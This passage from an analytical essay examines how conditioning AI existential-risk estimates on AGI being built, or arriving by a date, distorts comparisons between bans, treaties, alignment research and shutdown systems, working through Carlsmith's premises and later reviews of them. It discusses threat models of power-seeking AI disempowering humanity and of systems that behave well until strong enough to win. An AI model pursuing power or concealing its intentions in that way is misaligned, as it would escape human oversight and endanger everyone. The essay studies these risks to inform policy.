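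Dung's objection does not affect how a ban compares with alignment. A fifth layer with a 20% chance of working would shrink the two benefits to 5.5 and 4.8 points without changing their order. Interactions between layers are a bigger problem, because work on one layer may strengthen or weaken another.

### Accidents and the chance of a ban

Cappelen and colleagues think that work to prevent AI accidents might make a ban on AI research less likely. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, nobody is hurt, and nobody feels a need to halt AI development. By 2040 developers have a stronger system that can get past the same technology, and it destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned further research in time.

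They conclude that much safety research has a hidden downside, though they say it is hard to estimate and warn against inferring that any particular accident is better left to happen. Preventing an accident also prevents the harm it would do directly, and many accidents would do little for the chances of a ban. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident or near miss into support for a ban. Their conclusion also gives them some reason to prefer rules that make companies pay for damage afterwards over licences that would prevent accidents.

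The cultural plateau fan's figures show how conditioning on powerful AI would hide this downside. Suppose accident prevention raises the chance that oversight works from 10% to 20%. Given powerful AI, this cuts the chance of doom by 8 percentage points, whatever its effect on the chance of a ban. Across all futures, the cut is 5.3 points if the chance of a ban stays at 30%, but zero if that chance falls to about 21%. If it falls further, accident prevention raises total risk, while the figure conditional on powerful AI still shows an 8-point improvement.

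It is uncertain whether accidents lead to bans. Cappelen and colleagues cite airships after the Hindenburg disaster and nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as precedents. But they concede that cars kill more than a million people a year and have not been banned, and that no lesson from an accident has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years. To lead to a ban, an AI accident would have to be large enough to alarm people, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to fix by adjusting that system.

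Two other philosophers, Sterri and Skjelbred, doubt in *Automation and Its Discontents* that such an accident will come when it is needed. They expect companies to describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one might come too late. There may also be no warning if dangerous systems behave well until they are strong enough to win. And campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident would have trouble using it convincingly afterwards.

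Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, adds that some risks build up without any early accident. Before a financial crisis, banks may run down their reserves for years while the system still absorbs every shock. If AI weakens institutions in the same gradual way, there may be no disaster to prompt a ban while a ban would still help.

The moral objection is that a regulator who relaxed the rules in the hope of a useful accident would be treating the victims as a mere means to protect other people. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they propose responding to accidents, not causing them, and deny that this amounts to allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense. This reply defends campaigners who only prepare for accidents, but it is less convincing for a government that chooses weaker licensing partly because more accidents will follow.

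Sterri and Skjelbred would rather win a ban through anger over job losses, which they think companies would find harder to dismiss as a glitch. Cappelen and colleagues reply that unrest over automation has usually delayed machines and seldom stopped them for good. They also point out that AI is harder to give up once an economy depends on it.

This does not show that accident prevention is a mistake. The evidence that it lowers the chance of a ban consists of a thought experiment and a few analogies, and nearly nine percentage points would be a large drop for successful safety work to cause. But a funder who assumes that AGI is built cannot consider whether accident prevention has this effect.

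### If building AGI is inevitable

People who condition on AGI being built often defend the choice by saying that competition makes AGI inevitable. If somebody will build it whatever anyone else does, assuming that it gets built rules out no real possibility.

Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to think a ban is unlikely. There is no worldwide agreement that AI threatens humanity's survival, and companies and governments expect large rewards from better systems. Even if they all agreed the risks were too great, each would have reason to continue, because a developer that wins the race keeps much of the reward while everyone bears the risk. A developer that stops alone gives up the reward and is still exposed to its rivals' systems.

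The defence works if AGI is certain to be built under every available action, because conditional risk and total risk are then equal. However, the race argument mostly supports the weaker claim that a ban is unlikely, and a high probability of AGI is not enough. If the chance of AGI is 95% and the risk given AGI is 20%, a campaign that lowered the chance of AGI to 93% would cut total risk by 0.4 percentage points. Safety research would have to lower the risk given AGI to about 19.6% to achieve the same reduction. The defence must therefore show that no available action could change the probability of AGI enough to matter.

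The available options depend on who is acting. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a European ban would do little to reduce the danger, because the United States and China would carry on. If so, a European government acting alone can assume that AGI is coming and lose little by it. The United States and China can't jointly reason this way, because the argument depends on the premise that they will continue, which is what they would be deciding. A private funder can't stop anyone from building AGI, but it can pay for diplomacy, monitoring of computer chips or public campaigning that might help governments agree. A few companies paused some of their work for days or weeks in 2026, so competition doesn't rule out every halt, though such short pauses are very far from a lasting ban.

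The length of the period considered also matters. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's argument for taking AI risk seriously, starts from the premise that artificial superintelligence is "just a matter of time". A commenter on *the basic argument for ai safety* objected that the chance in any single decade is very small. Both could be right, because at 5% a decade, the chance that somebody builds it is 40% over a century and 92% over five centuries.

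The same arithmetic counts against a ban lasting forever. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing in each decade, it has a 90% chance of lasting a century but only about a 5% chance of lasting three thousand years. The claim that AGI will inevitably be built is therefore much more plausible over the next few millennia than over the next few decades.

Even a ban that eventually collapses could be valuable. Sterri and Skjelbred note that it would allow more time for research on alignment and oversight, although they worry that a ban led by angry workers might also stop that research. An estimate of risk given that somebody *ever* builds AGI can reflect the benefit of the delay, because AGI built later may be safer. The contests' estimates are conditional on AGI being built "by 2070", so they exclude cases where the delay lasts past that year.

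Choices people make now may also be raising the probability of AGI. Vredenburgh observes that each new AI system adds little risk by itself, so a regulator who judges systems one at a time may never find one worth stopping, even if the whole series is too dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues respond that a careful decision-maker should account for how each year of development makes later development harder to reverse. AGI could then become nearly inevitable even if it was not at the start. The belief that AGI is inevitable may contribute to this if it persuades funders and governments that trying to prevent AGI is a waste of effort.

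So the defence can succeed for a particular actor over a particular period. But as a general reason to assume AGI will be built, it depends on a claim about the effects of treaties, campaigns and laws, and the race argument does not establish that claim.

### Making the condition the thing to prevent

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a conditional risk estimate of close to 100% in its title. "It" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly every mental task, built with anything like present methods and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build it and call for an international ban.

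The contests took AGI as given and asked how bad it would be. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same kind of probability as a reason not to take superintelligence as given. They also think that alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time, so they see the probability that anyone builds superintelligence as the only factor worth trying to change. An analyst who accepted their estimate and then compared actions "given superintelligence" would find almost nothing worth funding, because that condition excludes preventing superintelligence, the one action they think could work.

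The inevitability defence assumes that superintelligence is certain to arrive. If it were also almost certain to kill everyone, assuming its arrival would not distort the ranking of actions, but only because every action would be nearly useless.

Someone can accept the form of their argument but reject their number. At Beckstead's 15%, stopping AGI removes much less risk, and the benefits people would forgo count for more. Beckstead and colleagues thought that advanced AI could bring enormous progress against poverty and disease. A funder who gives weight to those benefits might reasonably oppose a ban at 15% and support one at 95%.

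## Where a chain of conditional steps is cut

Some arguments about AI risk depend on several conditions in a row, rather than a single one such as "AGI is built." A writer can assume the first few and report the risk given those. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the path to catastrophe into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

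The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of how gaining power over people would affect those plans. It may be unable to do most other intellectual work, so a system can be APS without being AGI.

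The deadline for every premise is 2070:

1. Developers will be able to make an APS system at a cost somebody can afford (65%).
2. Companies, governments or others will have powerful reasons to make one (80%).
3. Developers will find it far more difficult to make an APS system that never seeks power against their intentions than to make one that would do so but still looks good enough to use (40%).
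4. Once in use, some of these systems will try to gain power that nobody meant them to have, and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, taken together, "to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" (40%).
6. "This will constitute an existential catastrophe" (95%).

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. Someone who takes the first premise for granted leaves out its 65% and multiplies the other five probabilities to get 7.9%. Taking more premises for granted raises the result further.

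| Premises taken for granted | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| 1 | 7.9% |
| 1 and 2 | 9.9% |
| 1 to 3 | 24.7% |
| 1 to 4 | 38% |
| 1 to 5 | 95% |

One person's beliefs could therefore appear in a headline as a 5%, 25% or 95% risk. The premises that Carlsmith doubts most make the biggest difference, since assuming that a premise with a 40% probability is true multiplies the risk by 2.5.

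### Which decisions disappear

None of the six premises is simply that somebody builds AGI, or even an APS system. Premise 1 is only that people could build an APS system at a bearable cost, and by premise 4 companies have deployed some. The decisions to build, deploy, restrict and correct these systems are spread over premises 2 to 5.

Taking premise 1 for granted is therefore fairly harmless, except when evaluating a restriction on research or computer chips strict enough to stop APS systems from becoming feasible before 2070. The premise resembles the assumption that powerful AI is technically possible, which did not reduce the benefit of a ban in the four-layer survival model.

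Premise 2 depends mostly on technology. Carlsmith gives it a 20% chance of being false, mainly because planning and strategic awareness may not be very useful, and collections of specialised systems may do most tasks instead. A funder could try to make that outcome more likely by paying for good specialised tools.

Alignment research affects premise 3, and so do some laws. Carlsmith expects regulation, liability and public backlash to make companies less eager to deploy a system whose behaviour they cannot vouch for, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance.

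A treaty against building APS systems would make premise 4 false even if premises 1 to 3 were true. Licensing deployment and responding well to smaller accidents also act on premise 4. Premise 5 covers correction after serious damage. Carlsmith imagines product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and after a frightening enough failure even "large-scale bans on certain automated systems". Anyone who grants premise 5 has assumed that all of these failed or never happened. Premise 6 is largely a judgement about what would be lost, and policy can do little to change that.

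Suppose a funder can pay for one of three projects (the effects are invented). Alignment research would lower the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 35%, a treaty would lower that of premise 4 from 65% to 55%, and a system for shutting down rogue AI would lower that of premise 5 from 40% to 35%. The table shows the fall in risk, in percentage points, that the funder would calculate for each project, depending on which premises the funder takes for granted.

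| Premises taken for granted | Alignment research | Treaty | Shutdown system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |

Granting the first two premises nearly doubles each project's apparent benefit but doesn't change their ranking. This is expected from the test for harmless conditioning, because none of the three projects affects premises 1 and 2, and all are equally useless if either is false. Granting premise 3 as well makes alignment research look worthless. If the funder also grants premise 4, the shutdown system looks like the only project worth funding, and its benefit looks more than seven times as large as it really is.

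A researcher who studies how to respond to a rogue AI has good reason to start from premise 4, since the response matters only in futures that contain one. But it would be a mistake to compare the resulting 4.8 points with the 0.8 points that someone else calculated across all futures for a treaty.

### Carlsmith's warnings and revision

Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he entered his lowest and highest plausible values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also worries that most people he discusses the subject with are already concerned about it.

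Carlsmith gives three general warnings about multi-step estimates. People may underestimate how much the truth of the early premises should change their view of the later ones. The answer may depend on how many premises the writer lists, because people hesitate to give any of them a very high probability, though he notes that an argument with few premises can hide steps it needs. And catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false, for instance if somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when there is no strong incentive to do so. The product is therefore a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two.

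In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises. A change in premise 1 or premise 4 alone could not explain the increase, because raising either to certainty gives only 7.9%. Premise 3 or premise 5 alone could explain it by rising from 40% to at least 78%. A funder who heard only the new total would not know whether he had become more worried about alignment or about humanity's ability to recover from a failure, and the two worries would justify different grants.

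The 2070 deadline is also out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On that view, premise 1 is close to certain, and multiplying Carlsmith's other five figures gives about 8%. But he chose those figures for a forecast that ran to 2070, and one reason he gave for hope about premise 3 was that "50 years is a long time to make progress". Anyone who now raises the probability of premise 1 towards 100% should probably raise that of premise 3 too.

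### Reviewers in a different order

Twelve reviewers of the report gave probabilities of their own, and their totals ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The order of the reviewers depends on where the chain is cut. One of them, Tarsney, put the total risk at 3.5%, and another, Wallace, put it at 2%, so Tarsney seems the more worried. But Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, against Tarsney's 55%. If feasibility is taken for granted, Tarsney's remaining answers give a risk of 6% and Wallace's give 17%. (Wallace gave no figure for premise 6. Using Tarsney's 80% there would bring the 17% down to 14%.)

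Tarsney and Wallace could reasonably disagree about grants even though their totals are close. News that APS systems were feasible would also raise Wallace's estimate much more than Tarsney's.

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, then paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have the report reviewed by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In 2022, they first read the report and gave probabilities independently. Good Judgment later moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and others could join, and opened a last round of updates in May 2023. The results below are the medians of everyone's final forecasts.

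| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall risk | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which are that the systems will be feasible, tempting to build and hard to align. Their figures imply a 42% chance that all three are true, compared with 21% on his. If all three are true, though, he put the remaining risk at 24.7%, while their figures imply 0.5%. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about what happens after those premises are met.

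Those later premises depend heavily on human decisions. If the superforecasters chose low figures because they expect governments and companies to respond well, their 1% already assumes that response, as Ord's 10% assumes a serious effort. The 1% would then be a poor argument for doing less. Their answer to premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would more likely than not fall short of an existential catastrophe, is partly a moral judgment. Counting every permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe raises the product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

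The superforecasters in the same project also gave a much higher figure, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, given AGI by 2070. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. The 1% and the 6% differ in condition, horizon and definition, but the effect of the condition can be separated from the other two.

If every catastrophe counted in the 1% happens in a future with AGI by 2070, the risk by 2070 in those futures is 1% divided by 40%, so the condition alone can raise the estimate to at most 2.5%. The rise from 2.5% to 6% must come from the extra 130 years and the wider definition, which includes catastrophes that do not satisfy all six premises. These two effects can't be separated because nobody asked for the risk by 2070 given AGI by 2070. Multiplying 6% by 40% gives a total risk of 2.4% by 2200 from AGI that arrives by 2070.

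The definition of the technology also matters. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070 and AGI a 40% chance of existing by then. A writer who treated the two as the same event might divide the 1% by 80% and report a risk "given AGI" of 1.25%, whereas dividing by the forecasters' 40% for AGI gives 2.5%. All these calculations are approximate because medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other, which also explains some of the gap between the 0.2% product and the stated 1%.

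Carlsmith changed his view only a little. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions that won't be settled for decades, where they have less of a track record.

### Does multiplying many steps make the answer too low?

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was the only one of the twelve reviewers above 77%. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) responds to a shorter version of the argument, from Carlsmith's appendix. This version keeps the premises about feasibility and alignment, drops the one about incentives, and merges the rest into a single premise that deployed systems disempower humanity catastrophically. Carlsmith's probabilities for the three premises are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. Soares's are 85%, 95% and 95%, which give 77%.

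Soares argues that long chains of premises push estimates down, a problem known as the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster who wants to look reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50%, so with *n* premises the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three premises and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two.

The remedy is to let the later probabilities become extreme where the earlier premises justify it. Suppose that half of possible worlds have competent governments and half incompetent ones, and that premises 4 and 5 each have a 10% chance in the competent worlds and a 90% chance in the incompetent ones. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and a careless forecaster would multiply these to get 25%. The true chance that both happen is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81, or 41%. This is another composition effect, because granting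 premise 4 removes most of the competent worlds and so raises the chance of premise 5 to 82%.

Soares also objects that Carlsmith breaks only catastrophe into steps that must all happen. Survival can be broken up in the same way. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give only a 22.5% chance of survival, even though no single requirement looks unlikely. (Soares offers these as an illustration, not as his own estimates.)

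Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three conditions, so multiplying their probabilities understates its chances. He also thinks some claims do have many parts. For example, the chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark attacks should be tiny however the steps are grouped. He thinks an author should divide an argument where the uncertainties are separate, and make any shared cause, such as general incompetence, a separate premise.

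Some evidence indicates the size of the effect. Soares also gave quick answers to all six premises, which multiplied to 69%, against 77% for three. The difference is real but small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%. Carlsmith's answers barely changed with the number of premises, though he had tried to keep them consistent. The superforecasters' product was a fifth of their stated overall risk. In a survey of 42 people, described below, the product was 18.7% and the direct answer was 23.2%. Multiplying gave a lower number each time people did not aim for consistency, as Soares would expect, but nobody knows whether the direct answers are better.

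Most of the disagreement is about the world. Soares expects less time, a harder alignment problem and a poor response to warnings. He points to Covid-19 as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicts that it won't lead the world to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also thinks few AI systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. Carlsmith answered that if an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, the world might well ban further research and enforce the ban with threats of war.

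This affects which projects look useful. If Soares is right, premises 4 and 5 describe almost the same event, and a shutdown system designed to act between them would rarely have time to help. The three-premise version can't represent this disagreement because it combines deployment, damage and correction in one premise. It is less prone to the multiple-stage fallacy, but it no longer shows readers the effect of a policy that acts between deployment and disempowerment.

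### A low typical risk and a few dangerous worlds

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates (2022) draws the opposite lesson from the same chain. Bates argues that forecasters have overestimated the danger because they multiply single best guesses and ignore how uncertain each is.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they assumed somebody invents AGI and added a step in which nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task. A computer then generated 5,000 forecasts, each time picking a random respondent's answer separately for each question and multiplying the answers together.

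The risk was below 3% in slightly more than half of the simulated forecasts and 50% or higher in about 5%. According to Bates, the best single estimate was 1.6%.

Low results are common because one low probability is enough to produce them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%. Later steps can't offset the 10%, because even a step at 100% leaves the product unchanged.

The method comes from a 2018 study of why nobody has detected alien civilisations, by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. Bates explains it with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so finding an empty sky should not be surprising. The average is therefore a bad guide to the chance that any civilisations exist.

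Readers of the essay objected that this reasoning does not apply to AI risk, because the quantity being averaged is already a probability. If half of all possible worlds have a 1% risk of catastrophe and half have a 50% risk, the overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 25.5%. Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the appropriate root and converting the result back to a probability. In the example, this method gives 9%, which understates the chance of catastrophe.

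If the simulation's results represent possible worlds, the overall risk can't be 1.6%, because the 5% of worlds where the risk is at least 50% alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. The ordinary average of the simulated forecasts was about 9.6%. This is well below the survey's 18.7%, but the two figures use different averages, since Bates obtained the 18.7% by averaging the answers to each question with the geometric mean of odds. When the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages, however uncertain each step is, so uncertainty does not cause the fall from 18.7% to 9.6%.

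Bates defends the geometric mean as a reasonable way to pool opinions, and cares more about the spread of the results than about any average. But the spread has a problem too, because the simulation mixes different people's answers. If one forecaster gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 2.6%, because nearly every simulated forecast includes at least one 10%. If the two disagree because they have different overall pictures of the world, the mixed forecasts represent a view that neither holds.

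When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the geometric mean to about 7%, so the 1.6% depends a good deal on a few very low answers. The claim that the risk may be concentrated in a minority of dangerous worlds is less sensitive to these changes than the headline number is.

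That concentration matters even to a funder who rejects the 1.6%, because it makes information valuable. Suppose that 90% of possible worlds have a 1% risk and 10% have a 60% risk, for an average of 6.9%. A long halt to AI development would remove the risk but would harm society as much as a 10% chance of catastrophe. A government that knows only the average would accept the 6.9% risk rather than halt. If it could first learn from research which kind of world it is in, it would halt only in the dangerous kind, and its expected loss would fall to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. The research is therefore worth as much as cutting the risk by five percentage points. If every world had a risk of 6.9%, the research would be worth nothing, because no finding could change the decision.

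Bates therefore recommends spending more on finding out which kind of world we are in. In the simulation, one of the most informative questions was whether an AI that had gained some power could go on to disempower humanity, which is Carlsmith's premise 5. The experts in the survey averaged 76% on this premise, compared with 57% for the whole group. The superforecasters gave it only an eighth of the probability that Carlsmith did, which was proportionally their largest disagreement with him.

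But when people disagree about such a step, a survey can't show whether they disagree about a fixed fact or about what others will choose to do. The chance of containing a rogue AI, unlike the difficulty of a given alignment method, depends partly on preparations that nobody has made yet, such as a reliable way to shut down data centres. A funder who treated that chance as a fixed fact might pay for studies of containment and neglect the preparations that would make it possible.

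## Conditioning on AGI arriving by a date

Both essay contests asked about the risk given AGI by 2070, and Carlsmith gave all six of his premises the same deadline. Other people in AI safety argue for planning around AGI in the next few years. An estimate that covers only AGI before a deadline leaves out the benefit of delaying AGI past it, a distortion known as truncation. Settling on one likely arrival date can also distort strategy, because people may neglect work that would be useful if AGI arrived at another time.

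### Efforts that change the date

Suppose a forecaster is sure that somebody will build AGI eventually and divides the future into three periods (the figures are invented).

| AGI arrives | Probability | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 50% | 30% | 15 points |
| 2035 to 2070 | 30% | 10% | 3 points |
| After 2070 | 20% | 5% | 1 point |

The total risk is 19%. The risk given AGI by 2070 is 18 points out of 80, or 22.5%.

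Now suppose an agreement to limit computer chips moves ten percentage points of probability from the first period to the second, and the delayed futures take on the second period's 10% risk. Total risk falls to 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 17%, and the risk given AGI by 2070 falls to 20%. The risk given AGI by 2035 stays at 30%, because the agreement makes AGI by 2035 less likely but no safer.

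A funder who considers only futures in which AGI arrives by 2035 would therefore see no benefit in the agreement. If safety research could lower the risk in those futures from 30% to 27%, this funder would prefer the research. Over all futures, however, the agreement lowers the risk by 2 percentage points and the research lowers it by 1.5.

A 2070 deadline fixes that comparison but causes similar trouble with longer delays.

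| Ten points of probability move | Total risk | Risk given AGI by 2070 | Risk given AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 19% | 22.5% | 30% |
| From before 2035 to 2035–2070 | 17% | 20% | 30% |
| From before 2035 to after 2070 | 16.5% | 21.4% | 30% |
| From 2035–2070 to after 2070 | 18.5% | 24.3% | 30% |

The delay from before 2035 to after 2070 reduces total risk the most, but someone who conditions on AGI by 2070 would think the shorter delay was better. In the last row, total risk falls while the risk given AGI by 2070 rises. This composition effect occurs because the futures that moved past 2070 had a risk of only 10%, so removing them raised the average risk of the rest. Pushing AGI past a deadline lowers the conditional risk only if the delayed futures were more dangerous than the average future in which AGI arrives by the deadline.

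### How much safer a delay makes AGI

These benefits depend on delayed futures taking on the later period's risk. If they kept their original 30% risk, total risk would stay at 19%. Wide periods can also make a short delay look too valuable. Delaying AGI from 2034 to 2036 moves it into the second period, but two more years of safety research would be unlikely to cut the risk from 30% to 10%.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, put the risk at 50% if somebody had built superintelligent AI in 2022, and guessed that each further year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point. At that rate, an agreement that delayed AGI by two years in a tenth of all futures would cut total risk by 0.2 points. The 2-point fall in the example would require a 20-year delay in those futures.

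Waiting also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that an aligned superintelligence could protect against. McAleese shows that natural disasters matter little here, since a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century adds only 0.0001 percentage points a year. Ord's estimates for everything other than AI come to roughly 7% per century, or 0.07 points a year, still far less than the one point of AI risk that a year of research might remove. But McAleese calls that one point very uncertain and aims only to be within a factor of ten. If the true figure were 0.1, the added risk from other dangers would nearly cancel the reduction in AI risk. Delay could also raise AI risk if a war broke out in the meantime, or if developers accumulated computing power that let them advance very suddenly afterwards.

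Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect existential risk from AGI to be lower the later AGI arrives, with a steep drop at first and little change after 2040. As of November 2025, their estimates in *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022) were 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–29, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–59 and 15% for 2060–99. At those estimates, moving ten percentage points of probability from 2025–29 to the 2030s would cut total risk by 2.2 points, while moving ten from 2040–59 to 2060–99 would cut it by 0.1. The estimates don't show how much a deliberate delay would reduce risk, since AGI might arrive late simply because it was hard to build. Metaculus also won't score the question until 2125, so forecasters have little incentive to answer carefully.

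### Probability times leverage

Most individuals have almost no influence over when AGI arrives, so truncation does them little harm, but they still have to choose which arrival date to prepare for. A plan that assumes a single date usually fails the second condition of the test for harmless conditioning, which requires all available actions to do equally well if the assumption is false. For example, a programme that trains students is nearly useless if AGI arrives next year but could be very valuable if AGI takes another decade.

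Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares AGI arrival dates by multiplying each date's probability by its leverage, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if AGI arrives then. Adding the products for every date gives the effort's expected benefit. MacAskill and Taylor set the probabilities aside and tried to estimate how leverage varies with the arrival date.

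One analysis covers three scenarios, in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably does this first, progress then speeds up sharply, and governments have made few preparations. In the 2035 scenario, institutions have had a decade to get used to AI, and there is a substantial chance that China is leading. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

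MacAskill and Taylor also separate two ways to do good, and calculate leverage differently for each:

- For work against AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk times the value of a future without takeover.
- For work to improve futures without takeover, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, leverage is the increase in their value times the probability of avoiding takeover.

Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is likely to go well, so someone comparing dates needs to consider how well that future would go as well as the takeover risk for each date. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of a future without takeover in the three scenarios. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that reaching one requires overcoming four obstacles. Each percentage below is conditional on humanity having avoided takeover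 and overcome the obstacles in the rows above it.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
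| No failure of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four percentages for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which leaves the order of the dates unchanged.)

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of a lead big enough to overpower every rival and China a 10% chance. Taylor puts the risk of extreme concentration at 22% under American dominance and about 50% under Chinese dominance. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. In the later scenarios, slower progress makes an American coup less likely, but Taylor raises China's chance of dominance to 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. The estimate for 2045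 therefore includes a forecast of geopolitics two decades ahead.

To have the same leverage as work aimed at the 2035 scenario, work aimed at the 2027 scenario must achieve a larger reduction in takeover risk within its own scenario. The reduction must be 29% larger on Taylor's figures (0.27/0.21 ≈ 1.29) or 54% larger on MacAskill's (0.068/0.044 ≈ 1.54). For work aimed at 2045 to match work aimed at 2035, its reduction would have to be 93% larger on Taylor's figures or 58% larger on MacAskill's.

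The two authors disagree by a factor of about five on how good the future will be in the 2027 scenario, but their break-even thresholds are fairly close because each threshold depends only on the ratio between an author's estimates for the two dates. The thresholds don't account for how likely each date is. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, both thresholds halve, and work aimed at 2027 can be the better choice even if it cuts takeover risk by less.

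MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend later AGI arrival dates, such as 2045, for work to improve futures without takeover. They expect takeover to be less likely if AGI arrives later, because society will have had longer to prepare and progress during the automation of AI research will probably be slower. They could not tell whether the opportunities for improvement would be larger or smaller in that case.

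### How easily the ranking could change

MacAskill and Taylor warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 above 2035. They initially expected the future to be most valuable on long timelines, but changed their minds while filling in the table. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

Judging by their table, this modesty seems justified. They name extreme power concentration as the main reason the 2027 scenario is less valuable, but the first row accounts for only a small part of the gap between 2027 and 2035. Most of the gap comes from the rows on values and moral reflection, though milder concentration of power does affect the row on values. If those two rows were the same in both years, the break-even would drop from 29% to about 4% for Taylor and from 54% to about 6% for MacAskill. Taylor describes the numbers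 in both rows as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt particularly unsure about the last.

So the note is weak evidence that 2035 is the best date to prepare for. It is better evidence against the common assumption that the date with the highest takeover risk is also the date on which work matters most.

### The case for acting on early dates

MacAskill and Taylor accept that early dates have some advantages. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists arguments on both sides and slightly favours early dates. Delaney suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived.

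One argument for focusing on early AGI is neglectedness. If AGI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on safety, so each contributes more. If it comes later, governments and other funders may deal with much of the problem. The reply is that people who start now will also have more to contribute later. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate its resources would be two to six times as large in eight years. Delaney adds that many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence later.

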